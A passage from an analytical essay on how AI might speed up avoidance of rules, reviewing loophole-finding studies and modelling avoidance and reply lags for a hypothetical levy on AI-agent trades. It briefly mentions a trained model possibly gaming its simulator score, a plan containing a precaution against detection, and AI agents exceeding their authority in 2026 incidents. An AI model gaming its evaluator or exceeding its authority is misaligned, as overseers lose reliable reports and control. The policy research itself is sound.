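I think memory explains a good part of the result on real rules. A new rule on AI agents would have no amendments for a model to remember, so we can't use the 61 per cent figure to forecast how many of its gaps a model would find. The figure may still be more relevant than the objection suggests, because people reuse old ways around rules. Banks avoided Regulation Q through foreign branches and affiliated companies, and a lawyer who knew that history would check whether a new rule could be avoided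 in either way. A model that has read about thousands of old loopholes can do the same.

### When models score the results

SocioHack depends on one model to simulate the consequences of a plan and to decide whether the plan matches an amendment. The matching seems fairly reliable. Two people independently judged 100 pairs of plans and amendments and agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini matched the final human answers on 93 pairs. In three of its seven errors, it credited the trained model with an exploit when the plan did what the amendment required.

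But a broad plan can match many amendments at once. In the airline system, a single paragraph of tactics matched nine of the ten. It also included a precaution against detection, which suggests a breach of the airline's terms rather than avoidance. The 61.25 per cent probably includes other conduct that a lawyer would call a breach. (AI agents exceeded their authority in several incidents in 2026, but those were breaches too, and they don't show how well AI finds lawful gaps.)

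The simulator is harder to check. Eight people reviewed its interpretations of 64 plans, two to a plan, and 90 per cent of their verdicts were favorable. Both reviewers accepted the interpretation for 74 per cent of the 46 plans in which the simulator recorded some action. They judged only whether the simulator had interpreted each plan correctly, so their verdicts don't show whether the plan would have earned those points in the real world.

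Training might also have taught the model to write plans that score well in the simulator without finding real gaps. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking the model which of two plans would score higher, and it was right 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because training can shape what a model writes without enabling it to predict its own score.

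### Strategies that a tax lawyer graded

Tax law provides a better check on whether the gaps are real. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) had an expert in American tax law grade strategies written by large language models (LLMs). They started with 36 known strategies, 29 of them from a public Internal Revenue Service (IRS) list. An expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify each one.

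Researchers gave two models the relevant extracts of law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, then asked for a strategy. A strategy earned the top grade if it worked under those extracts, met the goal and made commercial sense, even if it differed from the known strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview earned the top grade in 11 of 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 7.

Memorization is less of a problem here. The models had almost certainly seen the public descriptions in training, but the IRS leaves out the details needed to carry out a strategy. However, the models had a great deal of help, because someone had already picked the few relevant provisions out of hundreds of thousands of pages. Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones would probably do better.

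One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found nothing like it in court decisions or IRS documents, and the expert gave it the top grade. But in a later article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the researchers call it "probably a loser in court".

The two judgments are compatible because the grade depended on the extracts the model received, while a court can consider other law. American courts can also look past the form of a transaction to its substance. Tax lawyers distinguish between a strategy with a "reasonable basis" in law, which may avoid penalties, and one that is correct and would survive a challenge. A strategy that a court would reject can still cost the government money, because many taxpayers hope that nobody will audit them.

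The researchers also thought taxpayers would probably have to report the new strategy to the IRS. Reporting would shorten the reply lag by alerting regulators to the gap.

Models often failed to recognize bad strategies. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 known strategies so that the strategy could not work, then asked newer models whether the altered version was at least arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken strategies, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20.

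The newer models' grades for complete strategies also agreed poorly with the expert's, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.48 (1 would be perfect agreement). When o1 only had to compare one step with a known answer, the correlation was 0.89. SocioHack's matching is closer to this easier task, but its feasibility ratings are closer to grading complete strategies, so they deserve less trust.

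### Flaws that lawyers planted

*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) reports much lower success rates. The title borrows a term for software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Volunteer lawyers wrote puzzles by taking real statutes on subjects such as food safety, telecommunications and data privacy, and making small changes that looked harmless but broke something important. One set of changes narrowed a few definitions, which made conduct legal that the law was supposed to prohibit. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write.

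Six models received the original statute and the altered one, and had to explain what was wrong. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 points, so its result isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The others scored between 2 and 7 per cent. A model again graded the answers, but its grades matched those of expert lawyers on all 25 answers the lawyers graded.

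Part of the contrast with SocioHack comes from how the tests counted success. Each puzzle had one correct answer, so a model that found a different flaw in the statute got nothing for it. The airline system in SocioHack had ten possible matches, and the model had 60 attempts with feedback. If a model finds a flaw one time in ten and its attempts are independent, its chance of finding the flaw at least once in 60 attempts is

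1 − 0.9^60 ≈ 0.998.

The attempts are not really independent, because a model that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again. Still, a low score on a single attempt can badly understate what someone could find by asking many times, if they have a way to recognize the right answer.

Some of the rest is probably due to models remembering known loopholes. The flaws the lawyers introduced were new, so no commentary on them existed. Sadler and Sherburn acknowledge that a model might recognize the original statute from its training, but the models had already been given the original and still mostly missed the change.

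### Turning the law into code

In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) used a conventional search program instead of a language model to look for loopholes. They translated selected company and tax laws from several jurisdictions into formal rules that a computer can apply exactly. The program then tried thousands of ways for a multinational company to set up subsidiaries and license its patents among them, and calculated the after-tax profit for each.

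If the law had treated equivalent businesses alike, every arrangement would have left about the same profit. Some left far more, and the differences came in sharp steps, each suggesting a distinct scheme. A second program looked for features the most profitable arrangements shared. It recovered the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme through which companies avoided billions of dollars in tax from about 2000 to 2020.

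The program's description was useful but incomplete. It found about two-thirds of the most profitable arrangements, and 83 per cent of the arrangements it picked out were in that group. (The paper gives the share it found as 99.4 per cent and lists 67.0 per cent under another measure, but its other figures fit only if those two labels are swapped.) Overall accuracy was 98.1 per cent, but a program that flagged nothing would have scored about 96 per cent, because on the same figures only about 4 per cent of the arrangements were highly profitable.

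This test covered one famous scheme, and the researchers chose the countries and laws that made it possible. They also wrote the formal rules by hand, because language models were not reliable enough at translating law into code. Fratrič and colleagues call that translation the main bottleneck. If a government published a rule on AI agents as code, anyone could search it for gaps from the first day without having to translate it.

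### Who gains from a cheaper search

Large companies can often already find gaps in rules with little effort. The LessWrong essay *can we rely on law* describes how Nvidia responded to American export controls on AI chips. After the government limited exports in 2022, Nvidia designed chips that fell just within the limits. The government tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia designed another chip, and a licensing scheme followed in 2025. Nvidia's engineers could read the threshold themselves, so an AI system would have saved them little time. An easier search would have changed little for stablecoins either, because a senator had proposed closing the gap before Congress passed the ban.

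Smaller firms and households could gain more. Suppose a tax lawyer charges $1,000 an hour, a rate that Blair-Stanek and colleagues say many exceed, and takes two hours to check a strategy (an invented figure). At o1-preview's success rate, finding one that works costs

2 × $1,000 × 36/11 ≈ $6,500.

The LessWrong essay argues that many areas of law work only because hiring lawyers to avoid them costs too much. A company hoping to save millions would barely notice that cost, but a shop hoping to save $2,000 would not bother. If models learn to check strategies reliably, avoidance could become worthwhile for many more people, much as money market funds made small balances worth moving.

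Strategies that fail could also slow regulators down. The newsletter Import AI (2026), commenting on SocioHack, predicts an "institutional DDoS", comparing automated exploitation of policy processes to an attack that floods a website with traffic. If thousands of people try plausible workarounds, regulators or courts have to consider each on its merits while the activity continues. The reply lag could then lengthen even if most of the workarounds are unlawful. This is a reasonable worry, but none of the studies measured it.

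Regulators can run the same searches before a rule takes effect. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 strategies to IRS researchers and published only five. *Can we rely on law* adds that governments control when a rule starts and could reserve the strongest models for their own use. But governments draft rules in public and move slowly, and a firm can search the final text with a model released after the drafters finished.

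Even a good search before a rule is enacted would miss many gaps. In SocioHack, training missed nearly 39 per cent of the gaps that regulators eventually closed, and those were probably easier to find than the gaps in a new rule would be. Drafters would also have to be willing to close the gaps they found.

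## Estimating how long a rule on AI agents would hold

Suppose a government charges a levy of 1 per cent on every trade between AI agents in a marketplace it supervises. The agents buy data, computing time and services from one another on behalf of people and companies, and the marketplace collects the levy when a trade settles. The history of Regulation Q can give a rough idea of how long the levy would work. There seems to be no published estimate for a rule of this kind, so the lags and percentages for the levy are original calculations, which are valid only if their assumptions are correct.

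### What the levy is for

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to form an economy that trades too fast for people to supervise. They worry that a failure among agents could spread to everyone else, as in the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. They also expect people with more capable agents to get better deals, and agents to negotiate faster and faster as each side looks for an advantage.

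A levy on each trade would make very rapid trading more expensive, and the revenue could help people who have weak agents or none. Tomašev and colleagues prefer other tools, such as auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, and do not propose such a levy.

The levy would also need legal infrastructure that mostly does not exist yet. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that AI agents have no equivalent of the registration that lets courts and tax offices identify people and companies. Without it, the marketplace's operator would not know whom to charge. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that governments may want to license agents for some kinds of work, or require developers to build agents that trade only on approved platforms.

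How well the levy works depends heavily on how open the marketplace is. Tomašev and colleagues use "permeability" to mean how much the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. If the marketplace were completely sealed, agents could not avoid the levy by trading elsewhere. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that a sealed marketplace would be useless, because agents have to buy things that people want and deal with ordinary businesses.

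Regulation Q had the same weakness. A corporate treasurer could escape its cap on interest by moving dollars from New York to London, where a deposit was nearly as good. If an agent can buy the same data outside the marketplace with the same money, the levy is similarly easy to avoid. Governments can try to make the marketplace less open, but Tomašev and colleagues stress that no single actor controls its permeability. It depends on what many governments, developers and users do.

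### How agents could avoid it

The simplest way around the levy is to find a seller in the marketplace and settle the trade elsewhere. The means of payment already exist. *AgentBank* (2026) describes x402, a protocol that lets software pay for each request in stablecoins, as well as similar systems from card networks and payment companies.

If the levy applies to payments, companies could also make fewer of them. Suppose two companies' agents buy $10,000 and $9,800 of services from each other in a month. Paying for everything separately would cost $198 in levies. If the agents kept a running tally and paid only the $200 difference, the levy would be $2.

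*AgentBank* proposes a system that could do this on a much larger scale, although its purpose is to make payments efficient. Agents would hold balances in a shared pool, like customers of one bank. When one agent paid another, their balances would change but no stablecoins would move on the blockchain, the public ledger that records transfers. A levy on transfers recorded there would miss every payment inside the pool.

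The government could define a trade broadly enough to cover all of these. Companies could then replace a million small purchases with one annual contract that their employees sign, and argue that the agents are no longer trading.

Large users would have the most reason to try. A company whose agents trade $20 million a year would owe $200,000, so it would recover a $20,000 switching cost in a little over five weeks. A household whose assistant spends $5,000 a year would owe $50, so it would need two years to recover a $100 switching cost. (These amounts are invented.) The company is also likely to have the better agent, and Tomašev and colleagues expect the most capable agents to be especially good at exploiting regulatory loopholes.

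### Dividing the avoidance lag into stages

AI would speed up some parts of avoidance more than others, so it helps to divide the avoidance lag into five stages: finding a gap, building a substitute that uses it, establishing that the substitute is lawful, persuading counterparties to deal with it, and spreading it among users. The table splits the 12.25 years that money market funds took to reach $10 billion across these stages.

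| Stage | What happened | Approximate dates | Years | Share of lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a gap | The ceilings bind, and Bruce Bent thinks of the fund | September 1966 to mid-1969 | 2.75 | 22% |
| Building the substitute | Bent and Henry Brown set up the business | Mid-1969 to end of 1970 | 1.5 | 12% |
| Legal clearance | The fund waits for the SEC's permission | 1971 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Winning counterparties | Brokers and bankers object, and hardly anyone invests | 1972 | 1.0 | 8% |
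| Spread among users | The press takes notice, other firms copy the fund, and brokers sign up their customers | 1973 to December 1978 | 6.0 | 49% |

The boundaries between the stages are judgment calls because the stages overlapped and the sources disagree about when the fund opened. Among the fund's counterparties, the borrowers whose debt it bought were easy to find, since banks and companies already sold short-term debt to anyone with $100,000. Brokers who could bring in customers were harder to persuade, and some started their own funds.

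For the levy, the substitute might be an exchange outside the marketplace. Its builders would need software, a legal opinion that the levy doesn't apply to trades there, and enough sellers to make the exchange worth visiting. Users would then have to send their agents there.

Once each stage has a speed-up, the new avoidance lag is

new lag = old lag × Σ (stage share / stage speed-up),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the stages. Suppose AI makes half of the lag 20 times faster and does nothing for the other half. The new lag is 0.5/20 + 0.5/1 = 0.525 of the old one, so 52.5 per cent of it remains. Even if AI made the faster half instantaneous, 50 per cent would remain. Slow stages therefore matter far more than impressive gains in fast ones.

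### How much faster could people build a substitute?

The best evidence on building comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, who was less likely to be using AI.

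Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, including agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They recorded 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and produced only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that other people can install).

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. In their model, AI's output and human effort are strong complements, so ever more code brings only a limited increase in finished software.

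New apps became more common too, but in four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of apps that failed to find even a modest audience rose. AI might similarly produce many more workarounds for a rule without many more people using them.

Treating these figures as speed-ups is a rough approximation, because they measure how much developers produce in a given period. A team that produces 30 per cent more releases a year might be working on more of them at once and still take just as long over each. The study also covers mostly public code, whereas a company avoiding a levy would probably write private software.

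They may also be out of date, because AI coding tools have improved quickly. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than before. But it considers its new measurements unreliable, partly because more developers refused to join a study that required them to do some of their work without AI.

### Would AI agents overcome customers' inertia?

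Almost half of the money market funds' lag was the time they took to spread among users, so the estimate depends heavily on how readily people switch. Bank depositors still switch slowly. *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits* (Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from more than 900 banks and finds that only 5 to 15 per cent of depositors open a new account each year. More accounts close because the depositor moves house or dies than because the depositor is shopping for a better rate.

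A one-point rise in short-term interest rates reduces the share of inactive depositors by only 0.4 points, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's study summary, *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits*. Most people therefore seem to stay with their bank because they aren't looking for a better rate, and a somewhat larger reward would not make many of them look.

Lu and Wu (2026), in *Banking on Inattention*, found more direct evidence in the transactions of over 26 million American depositors. They compared how quickly people moved money after a salary payment, which arrives on a known date, with how quickly they moved it after a tax refund, which does not. Refunds stayed in low-interest accounts much longer than salaries. Depositors with a larger difference in speed also withdrew less when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates.

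Lu and Wu then used a model to estimate that a 10 per cent fall in this inattention would reduce the value of banks' future profits from cheap deposits by about $186 billion, or roughly 7 per cent. They had digital banking in mind, but an AI agent that checked rates every day could reduce inattention much further.

Bankers and their advisers take this possibility seriously. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes agents that would move idle cash into higher-paying accounts, then return it in time for bills. In June 2025 the best online savings accounts paid more than 4 per cent, over ten times the national average. Crosman's *Customer use of AI agents will depress profits* reports McKinsey's warning that banks worldwide could lose $170 billion in profit if they did not adapt. Seay (2026) reports a survey of 402 bank executives in which respondents also saw AI financial advice as a threat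 to their deposits.

These are expectations, and similar ones have been wrong before. *The End of Deposit Inertia?*, by Curinos, a company that sells services to banks, notes that people had already declared the end of deposit inertia when real-time payments and one-click switching arrived. Curinos still thinks banks may no longer be able to rely on inertia.

There is some evidence that agents would act where people hesitate. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders in simulated markets changed their holdings to match their forecasts much more closely than human investors typically do. But those traders already controlled the money, whereas a household must first choose an agent, trust it and give it access to an account. These steps could be as slow as opening a new account is now.

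### Slow, middle and fast cases

To apply the formula to the levy, we need a lag without AI. Eurodollars took 2.75 years to reach material scale and money market funds took 12.25. Five years is a reasonable guess for the levy, closer to the Eurodollar figure because companies would probably owe most of the levy. For the levy, material scale means that 1 per cent of the trade that should pay it has moved outside it. For the reply lag, we use two years, which is between the 1.1 years for Eurodollars and the 4.0 years for the funds.

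The table divides the five years in the same proportions as the money market funds' lag.

| Stage | Years without AI | Slow case: speed-up | Middle case: speed-up | Fast case: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a gap | 1.12 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Building the substitute | 0.61 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 20 |
| Legal clearance | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Winning counterparties | 0.41 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Spread among users | 2.45 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
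| **Avoidance lag (years)** | **5.0** | **4.0** | **1.5** | **0.25** |
| **Effective share, two-year reply lag** | **71%** | **66%** | **43%** | **11%** |

In the middle case, the avoidance lag is

1.12/20 + 0.61/2.8 + 0.41/1 + 0.41/2 + 2.45/4 ≈ 1.5 years.

For the speed-up in building, the slow case uses the increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues report, and the middle case uses their increase in commits. The fast case assumes a speed-up slightly above their 17.3-fold increase in lines of code, as if people no longer had to review or manage anything.

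The speed-ups for finding a gap are assumptions. The SocioHack results make a large speed-up seem plausible, though nobody timed people on the same task.

To estimate spread among users, suppose that a tenth of the remaining customers reconsider each year, in line with the evidence on bank deposits. With a speed-up of 4, about a third would reconsider each year (1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34). With a speed-up of 20, 88 per cent would, but a speed-up that large would require agents to take over most of these decisions.

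There is little evidence on the other two stages. Common payment protocols should make it easier to find counterparties, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Legal clearance might take as long as it did in 1971, or no time at all. Exchanges, for example, could argue from the start that the ban on stablecoin interest did not apply to them.

In the fast case, the avoidance lag falls from five years to three months, and the effective share falls from 5/7 (71 per cent) to 0.25/2.25 (11 per cent). Regulators still take two years to respond, so avoiders have a working substitute for two of every 2.25 years.

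The middle case may still be too optimistic for this levy, because it assumes that nobody has built a substitute when the levy begins. Money market funds already existed when the rate gap reopened in 1977, and they reached material scale in 15 months. If agents can already trade outside the marketplace, 15 months is the better starting point. The middle case assumes that substitutes spread four times faster with agents, which cuts the 15 months to less than four and gives an effective share of about 14 per cent. Agents already have ways to pay outside any such marketplace, so this result deserves more weight than the 43 per cent, unless the government can make outside trade much less convenient.

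### If regulators use AI too

The effective share depends only on the ratio between the two lags, so it would not change if AI shortened both by the same factor. To keep it at 71 per cent in the fast case, regulators would have to respond in about five weeks instead of two years, and companies would have to adapt to a new version of the levy roughly three times a year.

AI could help regulators notice avoidance sooner. Tomašev and colleagues propose automated overseers that would monitor the market continuously, enforce simple rules and flag unusual activity. Other systems could freeze a suspicious transaction, and people would review the hardest cases. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes specialised AI agents for financial rules, including some that would track changes in regulation.

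But avoidance is lawful, so an overseer that enforces the levy as written would allow it. The overseer could still report that trade was leaving the marketplace, and people would then have to decide whether to change the rule. The Federal Reserve is adopting AI in its own operations, but faster internal work does not remove the need for consultation or political agreement. The OCC took about eight months to turn its proposal on stablecoins into a final rule, which dropped the presumption that would have narrowed the gap.

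Suppose that noticing the problem and drafting a reply take half of the two years, and that AI makes this half 20 times faster, while consultation and politics take the other half and do not speed up. The reply lag then falls from two years to 1.05, which changes the effective share as follows:

| Case | Reply lag of 2 years | Reply lag of 1.05 years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 66% | 79% |
| Middle | 43% | 59% |
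| Fast | 11% | 19% |

In the slow case, the levy would work better than it would have without AI, because regulators gain more than avoiders do. In the middle and fast cases, regulators can't keep up unless they also spend less time on consultation and politics. They have occasionally done so, as when the Federal Reserve used its existing powers to suspend an interest-rate ceiling in the same month as the Penn Central bankruptcy. But banks wanted that ceiling removed, and closing a gap that companies were using would probably meet more resistance.

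The closest published work, *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), simulates firms that learn to exploit rules while regulators adapt. It does not estimate how many months or years a rule would last, but its results suggest that updating rules alone may not achieve much. Adaptive regulation reduced the simulation's measure of harm to consumers from 0.202 to 0.194. It barely changed how closely firms' conduct clustered around the legal limit, and that small effect was statistically unstable.

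Rules written for computers to apply, without later updates, worsened this clustering from 0.367 to 0.411. That matters here because the marketplace would probably enforce the levy through code. However, these numbers depend on assumptions about how firms learn, so their size is little evidence of what would happen in real markets.

### Which assumption matters most

The table starts from the middle case, which has an effective share of 43 per cent, and changes one assumption at a time. The ranges for the two lags come from Eurodollars and money market funds, and the speed-ups range from the values in the fast case to those in the slow case.

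| Assumption | Range | Effective share |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance lag without AI | 2.75 to 12.25 years | 29% to 65% |
| Reply lag | 4.0 to 1.1 years | 27% to 58% |
| Speed-up in spread among users | 20 to 1 | 34% to 63% |
| Speed-up in legal clearance | 20 to 1 | 36% to 43% |
| Speed-up in building | 20 to 1.3 | 40% to 47% |
| Speed-up in winning counterparties | 20 to 1 | 40% to 46% |
| Speed-up in finding a gap | 20 to 5 | 43% to 45% |

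The avoidance lag without AI changes the estimate most, by 36 points, but the reply lag and the speed-up in spread have nearly as large an effect. Uncertainty about the historical comparison therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about AI, and studying more old rules could improve the estimate as much as testing more models.

The time needed to find a gap has little effect on the estimate, even though researchers have tested this stage more than any other. The middle case already assumes that AI makes it 20 times faster, so it takes about three weeks. If a model could find every gap instantly, the effective share would fall by less than one point. Evidence on how readily people let agents choose where to trade would be more useful than evidence on any of the other four stages.

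### Objections to using lags from the 1970s

The historical lags partly reflect changes in interest rates rather than how fast people worked. In 1971 and 1976, market rates were too low to give savers much reason to switch. The levy would cost users the same 1 per cent every day, so they would not have to wait for a stronger incentive to avoid it. For that reason alone, the five-year starting point could easily be too long.

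The estimated lag could also be too long because a few companies might account for most of the trade. Four banks did much of the Eurodollar borrowing in 1969, and they did not need to persuade millions of households to act. If a handful of companies ran most of the agents in the marketplace, one of them might move 1 per cent of the trade by itself. Evidence about depositors who were slow to move their money would then have little bearing on the lag.

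The formula also assumes that the stages follow one another and that users join gradually, but a developer could update millions of copies of an agent overnight, and every copy would start using the same exchange. Agents might also arrive at the same workaround without anyone planning it. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If something similar happened with the levy, finding the gap and spreading the workaround could happen at the same time, and dividing the lag into stages would make little sense.

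That concentration could also help regulators. In 1978, no regulator could change how millions of savers behaved, but a government could require a few large developers to build agents that trade only in the supervised marketplace. The levy might then last much longer than any of these cases suggests, at least among those developers' customers. To avoid it, users could turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but they would have to set these up themselves or find a company willing to do it.

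## Choosing rules and review dates

A government that can estimate how long people will take to get around a rule can also work out how quickly it would need to respond. If A is the avoidance lag and s is the effective share the government wants, the reply lag can be at most

A × (1 − s) / s.

To keep a rule effective 80 per cent of the time, regulators must respond within a quarter of the avoidance lag. The table shows this calculation for the levy on trades between AI agents.

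| Case | Avoidance lag | Longest reply lag for 80% | Longest reply lag for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 years | 15 months | 7 months |
| Slow | 4 years | 12 months | 5 months |
| Middle | 18 months | 4.5 months | 2 months |
| Substitute already available | Just under 4 months | 4 weeks | 13 days |
| Fast | 3 months | 23 days | 10 days |

The reply lag includes the wait for the next review, the time regulators take to decide and the notice they give companies. Avoidance might reach material scale the day after a review, so a cautious government should count the full interval between reviews as the wait. In the middle case, quarterly reviews leave about six weeks for deciding and giving notice. In the fast case, even monthly reviews could miss the 23-day limit.

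These limits apply when regulators respond by closing the gap. If they relax or repeal the rule, as they did with Regulation Q, a quick response weakens or ends it sooner.

### Who could respond in 23 days

Regulators can sometimes change a number that quickly, but rarely what a rule covers. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, caps what suppliers charge households on default tariffs. Under its *Price cap* (2022), Ofgem has five working days to calculate a new cap, and suppliers have another 25 to tell customers and apply it. The six-week total just fits the middle case with quarterly reviews but is nearly twice the limit in the fast case.

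Ofgem's routine updates only put new prices into an existing formula. Changing the formula took nine and a half months. Ofgem asked for views in December 2021, consulted twice, decided in August 2022 and applied the change that October. The FDIC took 22 months, from February 2019 to December 2020, to revise a limit on deposit rates at weak banks. Closing a gap in the levy would be more like these changes than like a routine update.

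Agencies move faster when they already have the power they need, as the Federal Reserve did when it suspended a ceiling in June 1970. In February 2023 the French finance ministry began updating a cap on loan rates monthly instead of quarterly. It used a consumer code clause that allows temporary measures when banks' funding costs change exceptionally, as it told Daubié, a member of parliament, in *Assouplissement du calcul du taux d'usure*.

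A law creating the levy could include a similar power. The agency might extend the levy to a new kind of trade for six months and consult companies during that time, rather than before the change took effect.

A credible threat to use such a power might also discourage people from building substitutes. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models money launderers who can keep evading a regulator by learning to stay under a fixed threshold. If the regulator commits to acting on early signs, they do better not to adapt at all. A regulator can stop laundering at once, though, because it is a crime. Avoiding the levy would be lawful, so the threat would work only if the agency could quickly change what the law covers.

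The agency would also have to notice the problem in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the European Union's AI Act for relying largely on reports that developers file before a product reaches the market. Developers must update some documents later, but periodic reports may not be enough to track agents that keep changing. In the fast case, a quarterly report could arrive three months after avoidance had reached material scale, which would be four times too late. The agency would need a continuous count of trades and someone with the authority to act on it.

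### What speed costs

Cutting consultation saves the most time, but it is hard to say how much regulators lose by it. Eberley (2019), in *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking—Interest Rate Restrictions*, told the FDIC's board that an early request for views had drawn more than 130 comments, 59 of them on the rate limits. Most of those 59 raised problems the FDIC had already identified, but they also suggested alternatives. The staff then proposed another 60 days for comments, which alone is more than twice the 23-day limit.

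Frequent changes also make companies less certain about the law. Those that expect the levy to change every few months might keep an outside exchange ready even when they have no use for it, much as Manufacturers Hanover kept its London dollars in 1970.

A late response can do harm of its own if it is too forceful. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, modeled agents that profit from misbehaving and a regulator that punishes them more often as misbehavior spreads. The regulator knows only how things stood some time ago. If the delay is too long, it goes on punishing after most agents have started to behave, then relaxes just as misbehavior returns. The result is repeated swings instead of a steady level. The longest delay that avoids them is

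π / [2k a x(1 − x)(1 − a/C)],

where k is how sharply the regulator reacts, a is an agent's gain from misbehaving, C is the punishment, and x is the share of agents misbehaving at the steady level. If k is 10, C is 1, and a and x are both 0.5, the limit is 2.5 time steps. A regulator that reacts twice as sharply can afford a delay of only 1.3.

In the accompanying simulation, agents that immediately exploited weak enforcement caused no trouble when the regulator had no delay. With a delay of eight steps or more, they produced large swings in 96 per cent of runs. Agents that never changed their behavior produced no large swings.

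If AI agents adjust 20 times faster, the tolerable delay in days becomes 20 times shorter. This result comes from one author's model of punishment, not of lawful avoidance, so it is weak evidence about the right delay for a levy. It is still a reason for a slow regulator to make small changes instead of large ones.

### Six ways to design the rule

Some designs need fewer replies from regulators than others. The table compares six, and a government could combine several of them.

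| Design | Main evidence | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie the limit to a market price | Caps on energy prices, loans and deposits | Regulators must maintain the index | Firms refuse business, or pay in ways the index leaves out |
| Define the rule by function | The gap in the stablecoin ban | It may cover harmless activity | Firms add token steps to change what a transaction is called |
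| Offer a permitted substitute | Money market deposit accounts | The government gives up part of the rule | Users come mostly from among people who were already complying |
| Test the draft with AI | SocioHack and similar simulations | Experts must check many false leads | The first real workaround was not on the test's list |
| Adjust or expire automatically | France's temporary loan-cap updates | People can time their conduct around the trigger | Lawmakers renew the rule without examining it |
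| Repeal | The end of Regulation Q | Any remaining benefit disappears | The original harm returns |

### Limits that follow a market

A limit that moves with the market avoids the main weakness of Regulation Q, whose ceilings stayed fixed while interest rates rose. But regulators have to choose a good index and update it often enough, and Britain, France and the United States have all had trouble doing so.

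Ofgem originally updated its energy price cap every six months. When wholesale prices soared in 2021, suppliers had to sell energy at a capped price based on older, lower costs, and many failed. By December 2021, the companies taking over their customers had made initial claims of £1.83 billion for the cost of doing so. Customers also moved onto the capped tariff unexpectedly, so suppliers had to buy expensive energy for them at short notice. Ofgem estimated that quarterly updates would reduce this risk by 74 per cent. Ofgem (2022) announced the change to quarterly updates, saying that a rate up to six months out of date was "no longer sustainable".

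France caps loan rates at one-third above the average rate lenders have been charging. For fixed-rate home loans of more than 20 years, the cap rose from 2.57 per cent in July 2022 to 3.05 per cent in October, too slowly for lenders whose costs were rising. Daubié complained that banks were refusing loans instead of lending at a loss. The ministry replied that new home loans had fallen only from €225 billion in 2021 to €218 billion in 2022. But in another answer, published by the Assemblée nationale, it accepted that the cap might have become too tight and obstructed household borrowing. After the switch to monthly updates, the cap reached 4 per cent in March 2023.

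The American example comes directly from the old deposit ceilings. Banks that are short of capital can generally pay no more than 0.75 percentage points above a national rate. The FDIC first calculated that rate from Treasury yields. By 2009, according to an FDIC notice, yields were so low that they were holding the cap down, so the agency switched to the average rate banks paid.

That index also failed. Market rates rose after July 2015, but the largest banks were slow to raise their published rates. Instead, they and others offered cash bonuses, negotiated rates and certificates with unusual terms, none of which counted toward the average. In May 2019 the cap on a 12-month certificate was 1.40 per cent, while the method Eberley proposed would have set it at 2.70 per cent. The final rule came in December 2020, more than five years after the average began to lag. It uses the higher of two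 measures, one based on what banks pay and the other on Treasury yields, according to the FDIC's *Interest Rate Restrictions*.

An index saves regulators from resetting a limit whenever prices move, but they still need to notice when the index stops working. They could tie the levy to the fees that outside exchanges charge. If those fees were 0.4 per cent, a company trading $20 million a year would save $120,000 a year by leaving to avoid a 1 per cent levy. A levy of 0.45 per cent would reduce that saving to $10,000, less than the $20,000 it might cost to switch. But outside exchanges could then cut their fees, which would lower the levy too.

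### Broader wording and permitted substitutes

Congress banned stablecoin issuers from paying interest, so exchanges pay it instead. A ban on anyone paying people to hold a stablecoin would have covered both issuers and exchanges. Similarly, the levy could apply to any purchase one AI agent makes from another, wherever they settle it.

A broadly worded rule would require regulators to decide when software counts as an agent, and whether an annual contract signed by employees has really replaced the agents' trades. They would also have to collect the levy from exchanges that might be abroad. The OCC dropped its presumption about stablecoin yield partly because its broad wording might have caught harmless arrangements.

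A permitted substitute gives people less reason to leave. Regulators allowed two such substitutes, bill-linked certificates in 1978 and money market deposit accounts in 1982. For the levy, a government might charge 0.2 per cent on trades that companies settle in bulk through an approved service. The company trading $20 million would owe $40,000 instead of $200,000, and would need six months instead of five weeks to recover the cost of leaving.

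The lower rate would raise more money only if more than four-fifths of the trade would otherwise have left. A government that introduces it too early gives up most of the revenue to keep companies that would have stayed anyway.

### Testing a draft before it becomes law

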